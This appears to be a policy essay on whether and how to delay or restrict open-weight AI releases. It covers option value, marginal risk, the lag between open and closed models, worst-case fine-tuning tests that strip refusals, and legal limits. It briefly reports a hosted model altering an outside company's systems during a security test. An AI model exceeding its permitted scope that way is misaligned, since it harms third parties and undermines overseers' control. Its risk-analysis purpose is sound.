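In the third week of July, after K3's launch, news reports described a renewed push inside the administration to ban Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought additions to the Entity List seemed certain. On the same day, Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies published their letter in support of open weights. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use (Microsoft, 2026). This is a good argument for keeping capable models available to defenders, but it does not show that everybody else needs them too. An article in Tech Policy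 Press also opposes a ban, calling it "a terrible idea", but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels.

No ban had followed by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models through distillation. He instead describes limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. The order against DeepSeek became public a few days later, and November's new rule restricted chips.

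*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could carry it out, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The points of control suggest that an enforceable ban would mostly restrict supply, through rules for American hubs, hosting providers and cloud firms. It would remove the most convenient copies, which could sharply cut American use of a model the size of K3, but it would leave almost every copy of a small model in place.

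Many of the remaining users could switch to an American model instead of evading the ban. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, published in June with 550 billion weights, scored 47.7 on a composite index of model ability, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware. Users who valued price or familiarity might accept the difference, but those who needed the strongest open model would have a reason to seek a foreign one.

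Hugging Face serves users worldwide, so a US order to delete Chinese models would remove them for people in other countries too, unless it only required blocking American visitors. An order that included derivatives of those models could also force the site to take down models backed by friendly governments, such as Singapore's SEA-LION.

A ban would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Courts have often treated computer code as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count. He recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections whether or not they do. A court might see an order to close a hosted service as ordinary business regulation, but an order to take down a file as a restriction on publishing. The government would then find it easier to act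 against hosts, which matter most for the largest models, than against hubs, where people get models of every size.

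## Whether irreversibility justifies holding a model back

Hubs, hosts and employers can switch off some copies of a published model, but the developer cannot regain control of them all. Until it publishes, a developer can still choose to release the model or withhold it. Economists have studied irreversible choices like this since the 1970s, and their work helps to show when delay is worthwhile.

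### What a delay is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how to decide whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a landowner would gain 10 by damming a valley. Left wild, the valley is probably worth 2, but there is a 20 percent chance that something in it makes it worth 32. On average the wild valley is worth 8 (80 percent of 2 plus 20 percent of 32), so building the dam looks better.

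Now suppose a survey would settle the question within a year. If it finds nothing, the owner builds the dam and gains 10. If it finds something, the owner keeps the valley, worth 32. The expected value of waiting for the survey is 14.4. Even if the year's delay costs 1, waiting is worth 13.4, compared with 10 for building at once.

The owner doesn't need to dislike risk to prefer waiting, since the calculation uses plain averages. The gain comes from keeping the choice open until the survey is finished. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the owner could remove the dam and get the valley back, or if no survey could settle the question, the owner would gain nothing by waiting.

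Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting, which also accounts for losses from delay. In the valley, the value of learning is 4.4 and the net value of waiting is 3.4.

The costs of a decision can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of money spent on equipment that serves only one purpose. Delaying an AI model can also cause irreversible losses, for example if a hospital's patients go without a better diagnostic tool for six months.

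*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies this type of reasoning to AI companies. In its model, a company alternates between quiet periods, small fixes it can reverse, and rarer moves it cannot easily undo, and it publishes less just before a big move. But the modeled company is managing its reputation, and a company that counted only damage to its own reputation would probably wait less often than the public would want.

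### A rule for waiting

Four quantities determine how much loss a delay can prevent:

- p is the chance that the model has a serious danger nobody has found yet.
- d is the chance that waiting reveals the danger, so that the developer keeps the weights private.
- s is the chance that an equivalent model appears anyway.
- L is the loss if people get the dangerous model, after subtracting any good it would do.

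A delay prevents the loss L only if the danger exists (probability p), the developer finds it (probability d), and nobody else publishes something just as dangerous (probability 1 − s). Waiting is therefore worthwhile if p × d × (1 − s) × L is greater than the harm the delay itself causes.

All the numbers below are invented. In the starting case, p is 2 percent, d is 50 percent and L is 500. If no equivalent model is expected, waiting saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5.

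| Case | p | d | s | L | Loss that waiting saves | Worth a delay costing 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 50% | 0 | 500 | 5 | Yes |
| Someone else will probably publish an equivalent | 2% | 50% | 60% | 500 | 2 | No |
| The same, but the danger is likelier | 6% | 50% | 60% | 500 | 6 | Yes |
| The delay is too short to learn much | 2% | 10% | 0 | 500 | 1 | No |
| The provider can switch the model off | 2% | 50% | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | No |

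The last row shows why irreversibility matters. A hosted model launched too early can do harm only until its provider switches it off, whereas published weights can do harm for years.

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, d is zero and so is the saving, however large the loss might be. Option value therefore supports a delay for testing the model, but not an indefinite delay without testing. The case for never publishing depends on whether the expected loss exceeds the total benefits of publishing. In the starting case, the expected loss is 2 percent of 500, or 10, so the developer should keep the weights private permanently only if those benefits are worth less than 10.

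Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, especially p. The rule is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people can agree that a model might cause a disaster but disagree about whether anyone would find out in time, or whether a rival would publish the same thing.

### Marginal risk

A release makes the world more dangerous only if people can do more harm with the model than without it. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that the debate about open weights should focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. In the rule, L should include only this added loss.

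Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that his team put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and compared the answers with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond those sources. Hadley considers the results a lower bound because the team asked each question only once and didn't press a model that refused. But the count of models doesn't measure how useful the answers would be to a real attacker, and one such answer may be of little use.

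Hadley says open models are among the most valuable developments in the field. He thinks a controlled release, or no release, may be right only when a model is highly capable and people can remove its safeguards.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Fifteen of Hadley's models added something beyond a web search, but a new model that gave the same answers would add very little beyond those fifteen. This is a fair reason not to single out the newest model, but the losses can add up when officials use it every time. If each of ten releases adds an expected loss of 2 and officials block only releases that add more than 3, they will allow all ten, for a total expected loss of 20.

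Developers also use hosted models as a baseline. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5. This comparison is limited, because an open model with the same abilities as a hosted one still adds risk if it is available to people the hosted provider would have cut off.

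### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The companies that published a letter supporting open weights on 24 July 2026 argued mainly about L and the cost of delay. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes many later signatories, among them Amazon, Cisco and SpaceX. The signatories argue that open models let small firms and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying for the most expensive models, and that competition lowers prices. They also argue that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

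The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a hosted model but poor for published weights, because by the time somebody has demonstrated the harm, it is too late to hold them back.

Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its own business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He writes that barring American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are seldom legitimate American businesses.

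Amodei's disagreement with the letter is about evidence. The signatories assume that broad access helps defenders, but he thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example is biology, where he fears that capable models could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory pre-release tests to settle the question.

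In terms of the rule, Amodei wants to raise d. A good test reveals more per week of delay, so it can justify a delay that would otherwise not be worthwhile. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons. Without that cooperation, s would stay high for any developer that obeyed the rules.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and Nvidia sells the processors people need to run downloaded ones. But they disagree less than the accusations suggested. Amodei rejects a ban, and the letter doesn't discuss mandatory testing, though it warns against "premature restrictions".

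### Whether release should be the default

The guest writer in AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. The writer points out that many others can limit the harm. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can control what they supply. The writer adds that keeping the best models closed would leave businesses and public agencies renting essential tools from a few large firms.

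The writer also says that estimates of risk should carry less weight when people have little confidence in them. Option value partly supports the opposite conclusion. The owner of the valley had good reason to wait, even though the survey would probably find nothing, because the survey was cheap and building was permanent. Low confidence is a reason to test before publishing if a test exists. Without one, the writer is right that uncertainty alone cannot justify a long delay. The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require independent evaluations before release, so its author and Amodei disagree less than they first seem to.

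Dries Buytaert, the founder of the Drupal web-publishing project, also supports publication by default, and on dri.es he sets a test for the exceptions. Before a government blocks a release, he wants clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of moving access to another country or another way of getting the model?

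Buytaert's first question is about marginal risk, and his second is about s. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed his threshold, but he expected that one eventually would.

The test treats a delay of a few weeks and a permanent block alike, though they need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a model's whole value to its users is 100, again an invented figure, and L is 500. If no equivalent model is coming, a permanent block is worthwhile only when p is above 20 percent. If s is 60 percent, p must be above 50 percent. A delay that reduces that value by 3 and has a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger is worthwhile when p is above 1.2 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. Buytaert's demand for "extraordinary evidence" is therefore sensible for a permanent block but much too strict for a short delay.

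### How soon an equivalent model appears

If open developers usually match the best closed models within a few months, holding one model back may only postpone the danger. Researchers estimate this gap by measuring how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score on the same set of tests.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models with an index that keeps the scale constant over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and it matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. No stronger open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gaps could be longer.

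AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, has the most useful tests of hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, gives similar estimates.

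| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best Chinese model, 177 for the best American one |

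Forecasts of the gap have been less reliable than measurements. In June, Dborin (2026, in *Prediction*) extended the trend of a single index and forecast that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had doubted the forecast himself, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented American chips and developers of closed models had made distillation harder. That is a projection, and Raschka's later figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is much lower.

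These figures suggest that s is high over a year and low over a few weeks. Someone will probably publish a model as capable as today's best closed one within about six months. But a developer that already has the best open model should compare itself with the next-best open developer. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, almost four weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, and Ergo still scored lower. On that index, no other open model would have taken K3.1 Pro's place if Moonshot had held its weights back for a month.

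A delay is also useful even if an equivalent model eventually appears. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The rule leaves out this benefit because it treats a loss delayed by six months as if the delay had achieved nothing.

In it, the loss from delay is also fixed, although a substitute reduces that loss for users. In the earlier case, s is 60 percent and waiting saves 2. If the equivalent model were available during the delay, users would lose 3 only in the 40 percent of cases without a substitute, or 1.2 on average. That is less than the 2 saved, so waiting would be worthwhile for the public. The developer might still refuse to wait, because it would lose its customers to the rival that published.

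Every developer can reason that its rivals will publish anyway, and if they all publish for that reason, the prediction comes true. A rule that bound all of them would bring s close to zero. A national rule can do this only partly, because the strongest open models come from China and the strongest closed ones from the United States.

### Z.ai's two-week wait

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own service on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3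 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). During the delay, Z.ai evaluated the model with selected security partners, and it then published the model under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The delay caused little disruption, because customers could already use the hosted version, but its benefit is less clear. Z.ai knew about the model's hacking ability before the two weeks began and published the weights anyway, so the delay could have prevented harm only if the tests had found something worse.

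Outside researchers took longer to reach their results. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported on 1 October that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and opposes such releases without prior testing, so independent confirmation would help. The tests still suggest that d was low for a two-week delay, though testers with access to the weights during those two weeks might have finished sooner.

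The case also supports both sides of the argument about attackers and defenders. Z.ai says that its security work with Chinese teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, of which 53 were public when it launched the model (My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*). If the count is right, this is a large benefit for defenders, but Z.ai announced it before publishing the weights. A developer can give defenders much of this advantage through hosted access. Open weights matter more to defenders whom a provider would refuse, such as foreign institutions that could not get Mythos 5.

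Attackers can exploit a flaw after its fix is published but before users receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks within that period. According to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts, and Mozilla closed a flaw used in the attacks after Epoch AI reported it. Both results come from researchers, so they show what the model can do but not how often criminals have used it this way.

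For software, a delay of a few months can help a good deal, because defenders can use it to find flaws and release fixes. Two weeks was probably too short for the volunteers and companies behind 269 projects to deal with more than two thousand reports. In biology, a delay of a few months would achieve less if Amodei is right that a defence takes years. The developer of a biologically dangerous model would need to keep the weights private for much longer, and its rivals would have to do the same.

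## Stop duties that work before release

A developer can obey an order to stop a model until it publishes the weights. On 20 July 2026, Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3, but the public could not download it. If someone with authority had ordered the company that day to keep K3 private, all four conditions for a stop would have held. Moonshot knew which servers held the files, whether it owned or rented them. It could delete the files or disconnect the servers. It had authority over its staff and contracts with its suppliers. Anyone could have checked whether it had published the weights on its Hugging Face page, which showed only a countdown to 27 July.

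It is harder to check that no copy has left the company. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and engineers copy the files to test and compress them. A developer that keeps no list of these copies could mislead an inspector without meaning to. A duty for this period should therefore start by requiring a register of every copy, where it is and who can open it.

A developer can commit to withholding any model that crosses a stated danger threshold. A government can have the power to delay publication, or to require a developer to host a model for some time before publishing it. None of these measures works if the weights leak first.

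### Keeping the weights private until the decision

Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, so a developer has to treat everyone who receives the files as a possible publisher. The developer can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold them. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 156 days to copy K3's 1.56-terabyte download. The same limit would still allow about 2.5 million page-length answers a day, because text takes up little space. It works less well for small models. A thief could copy a compressed, 60-gigabyte version of gpt-oss-120b in six days.

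Some governments already attach such duties to things developers need. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China case by case. One of its conditions, according to the National Law Review, is that cloud companies commit not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. Tse and colleagues note that the code of practice for the EU AI Act asks developers of the most capable open models to maintain cybersecurity protections. Protecting an open model's weights from theft matters only until the developer publishes them.

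### Release decisions tied to thresholds

Many large AI companies have published frontier safety policies, which became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a stated threshold, the company must take a stated precaution. Crossing a lower threshold might limit the model to verified users, while crossing a higher one might rule out public release. Nearly all the policies set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

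These policies assume that a company can add precautions after release, which it cannot do for published weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models. They also want developers to measure both how the model behaves at release and what a skilled outsider could get out of the weights.

Suppose a developer will not publish a model that can solve 40 percent or more of a set of hacking tasks. The finished model solves 30 percent, partly because it refuses some of them. After the developer's own team trains it to stop refusing and gives it practice on such tasks, it solves 45 percent. An open-weight model should fail because of the 45 percent result, though a hosted model with working filters might pass on the 30 percent result.

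According to Zhang, it is unclear whether companies' commitments to their own thresholds would hold under pressure, and laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require companies to disclose their practices. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework. They also compare Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company had flagged as potentially high-risk for weapons, with DeepSeek's R1. By July 2025, the updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. The comparison shows that two companies can make opposite decisions without any common standard for judging between them, but it does not show that R1 was as dangerous, because those benchmarks don't measure the abilities Anthropic was worried about.

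### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to apply such a threshold to open weights. In the summer of 2025 it delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, citing safety. It published the model on 5 August together with a study called *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

To simulate an attacker who has the weights, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be more capable of harm in two fields. For biology, they rewarded the model for success on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code that solved capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

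They then compared the results with those of other models. The main closed one was OpenAI's own o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" danger level in its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for such decisions. The open ones included DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall in both fields, but on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, Zhang reports, gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind. The other leading open models did about as well on that test, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

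OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI said it had adopted many of their recommendations. The reviewers could improve the test, but OpenAI still decided whether to publish.

The study measured what one capable team achieved with gpt-oss using the methods of 2025, so it could not establish the most that anyone would ever get out of the model. Another team might have better training material or combine the model with tools that did not exist yet. The small gap on the laboratory test also left little margin, although o3's own distance from the danger level mattered more.

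Even so, the test gave OpenAI a result that could have led it to stop the release while it still could. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### A hosted period first

A developer can learn more by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing it. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, for example by starting with a small trial group, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans. The developer could also let customers fine-tune their own versions of the model on its servers. It would then see what outsiders can make the model do, and could still close the service.

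Z.ai's two-week wait before publishing GLM-5.3 was a hosted period of this kind. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework, so the company is partly judging its own conduct.

A hosted period can also miss some threats if the developer announces the publication date in advance, because anyone planning to misuse the model can wait for the weights and avoid being watched.

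### Kimi K3's eleven days

When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, it promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) and The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* both report that it released them on 27 July. For those eleven days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still stop it.

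The cost of a hacking test was not an obstacle. The Indian Express gives K3's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test with 400 tasks, each using two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, would have cost $3,000.

Time was a bigger constraint. Zhang lists three main ways to test for dangerous abilities: automated tests, attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Automated tests fit easily into eleven days, and experts could at least begin their attempts. A trial with volunteers would usually take longer. AISI published its hacking results for GLM-5.2 a month after Z.ai had released the weights.

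The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that K3 was far behind the leading models at hacking in an independent British test, although Moonshot's own benchmarks had put it close to them. A threshold for hacking ability would therefore probably not have stopped its release. The result is not evidence about K3's abilities in biology.

Only Moonshot AI could run a worst-case fine-tuning test, because nobody else had the weights. It also did not release its technical report until 27 July, so outside testers had no account of how it had trained the model. In its announcement that day, Moonshot promised results from nearly 20 internal test sets but did not mention dangerous abilities.

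Even a worrying result would have reached few people who could act on it.

| Who | What they could do between 16 and 27 July |
|---|---|
| Moonshot | Postpone publication or keep K3 as a hosted service |
| The Chinese government | Order Moonshot to wait |
| Hugging Face | Refuse to host the files, though Moonshot could have used another hub or BitTorrent |
| The US government | Put pressure on Moonshot and on American companies, but not order Moonshot to wait |
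| The European Commission | Ask questions; its enforcement powers began on 2 August |
| British testers | Publish their findings |

The American government objected mainly to how Moonshot had made K3. According to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, White House officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of training on restricted Nvidia hardware, and Moonshot had not publicly responded. Neither accusation depended on how K3 could be misused. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly says that officials aimed trade and sanctions tools at fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not at open weights. Congress had two relevant bills before it from 23 July, including the FRONTIER Act, which would allow emergency orders, but neither was law.

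### Proposals for tiered release

Several researchers want to replace decisions like Moonshot's with agreed tiers, in which the most dangerous models get the narrowest release. They disagree about who should assign models to tiers and what should happen to those in the most dangerous tier.

| Proposal | Who decides | What happens to the most dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using thresholds that public safety institutes help to set | Only approved researchers may download them, or people use them in a closed environment |
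| Tse and colleagues | Developers | The developer suspends release until it has evaluated the model again |
| Toh and Jain | Preferably an independent evaluation body | Approved organisations get controlled access, and nobody can download the weights publicly |

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would keep most models open. For a model that exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value, they propose the kind of access that medical databases such as the UK Biobank give to approved researchers. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA. Although a leak from a medical database is serious, a single leak of a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control. Their other suggestion, a closed environment where researchers can use the model without receiving the raw weights, is much safer for models that nobody should publish.

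Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must hold back a red one. They would also match the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, with the lightest checks for those well below them. Their thresholds depend on an overall judgement of where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. This is sensible, because the same hacking ability matters less once defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit. But it also leaves a lot of room for a developer that wants to publish to argue its case.

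Toh and Jain give developers less discretion over a model's tier. They score a model on its capability, autonomy, intended field, and purpose and safety record, and place it in the highest of three tiers that any of these suggests, so a developer could not put a powerful model in the lowest tier by calling it educational. They also suggest that a model whose safeguards others can remove should get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Since fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of every current open-weight model, this rule could close far more models than they seem to intend.

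The choice matters for K3. Toh and Jain would probably have put it in their top tier, which they reserve for models at or near the frontier, and nobody could then have downloaded it. Under the framework of Tse and colleagues, its weak hacking results would have counted in favour of release, and Moonshot could have published it if its test results in other fields were also favourable.

### The American reviews of June 2026

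In June 2026 the US government began to take part in release decisions. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, with the government "approving access customer by customer", and OpenAI agreed, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies to agree before even a limited release. Altman told his staff that he did not want to work this way in the long term.

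The government has published little about the voluntary reviews that followed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that they apparently exclude open-weight models, and attributes this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He considers the reviews voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses could face export controls, as Anthropic had in June.

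Testing a model before release makes sense for open weights, but approving customers one at a time does not, because anyone can download the model. The government has more reason to test open-weight models than hosted ones, since it can still act against a hosted model after release. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose hosted Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a badly configured security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in holding that version to a lower standard.

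The best defence of the exclusion is that open models usually trail closed ones by several months, so officials may already have reviewed a hosted model with similar abilities. But they would have reviewed it with its filters and account checks in place.

### Whether a licence to publish restricts speech

In the United States, a government that requires permission before publication must take into account the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that block publication before it happens.

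The closest precedent is an encryption case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission. He sued, and a federal district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were speech, as an article in Lawfare recounts. In 1999 an appeals panel also found the restrictions unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing was decided. As SAN notes, the case never produced a final appellate ruling.

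The district court's reasoning relied on people being able to read source code. Nobody can usefully read 2.8 trillion weights, which weakens the comparison between weights and code. Another writer in Lawfare nevertheless argues that language models are "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression, and that courts should apply their strictest test to laws that restrict them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's answers are not messages from one person to another, since it may be that neither the user nor the developer agrees with them. It still accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

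If a court treated publishing weights as conduct with an element of expression, it might use the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the case of a man who burned his draft card in 1966. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* sets out the test and applies it to AI agents. A rule passes if it is within the government's constitutional powers, serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts expression no more than necessary.

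A rule against publishing a model that can break into computers has a fair chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, because the harm comes from what the model does. A rule against publishing one that explains how to make a weapon is more vulnerable, because the harm comes from what the model tells people. In both cases, a short delay for testing is less restrictive than a permanent ban, especially if the public can use a hosted version in the meantime.

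The most practical reply is Vagle's proposal to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor could delay a film only briefly before going to court, where it had to prove its case and the court had to decide promptly. A law on weights could include the same protections. A regulator would need good tests to justify each delay to a judge, but it should have those anyway.

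### Developers in other countries

An American licensing law would bind Amazon and Meta but could not delay a release by Moonshot. Critics conclude that it would hold back American developers while the weights people worry about were still released in China. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who adds that a ban would stop legitimate American users while others downloaded the model.

MacCarthy replies that the problem is jurisdiction rather than openness, since American law also has trouble reaching a hosted service in another country. He compares the objection to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, which has not stopped many governments from banning guns. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because a gun takes time and money to make and a copy of a file costs almost nothing. His proposal to make safety tests a condition of access to the American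 market for every model, wherever it comes from, is more convincing. Moonshot earns money from hosted access and from agreements with large hosting businesses, so it would have revenue at stake.

China would have to cooperate for this to work well, and there are some signs that it might. Z.ai helped write a framework under which developers should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. Tse and colleagues also note that China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called for model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules. These recommendations are not binding, and Z.ai itself published GLM-5.3 two weeks after warning about the model's hacking skills. But the Chinese government could turn them into orders, and it has the authority over Moonshot that Washington lacks.

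### What a test before release can miss

Even a developer that wants to comply may publish a dangerous model because its tests missed something. Toh and Jain make this point most strongly, arguing that a test covers one particular file and that the versions other people make from it might not have passed. Casper and colleagues explain that a developer cannot test every possible version because an attacker can vary the training data, the number of steps and the size of each adjustment, or combine fine-tuning with merging and other changes. Safeguards that survive one attack often fail against another.

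Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a serious problem for a regulator that wants to certify models, but less serious for a duty to stop, which requires proof of danger. A worst-case test that finds a danger gives the developer a reason to hold the weights back, and one that finds nothing leaves the public no worse off than without the test, as long as nobody treats the result as a guarantee.

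Developers can also leave a margin for improvements other people make after release. In the earlier example, the developer would not publish a model that could solve 40 percent of the hacking tasks. If outside teams had typically added another 10 percentage points to its previous models after release, it should lower the limit to 30 percent in its own worst-case test. The margin would be a guess for the first model, but the estimate would improve with each later model as long as the developer kept testing the versions other people made.

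Zhang suggests that developers also state beforehand which attackers a test is meant to represent, including their skills, money, equipment and time. A result against an amateur with a week gives little evidence of how the model would hold up against a well-funded team with a year. Once the developer writes this down, a regulator can ask for a harder test while the weights are still private.
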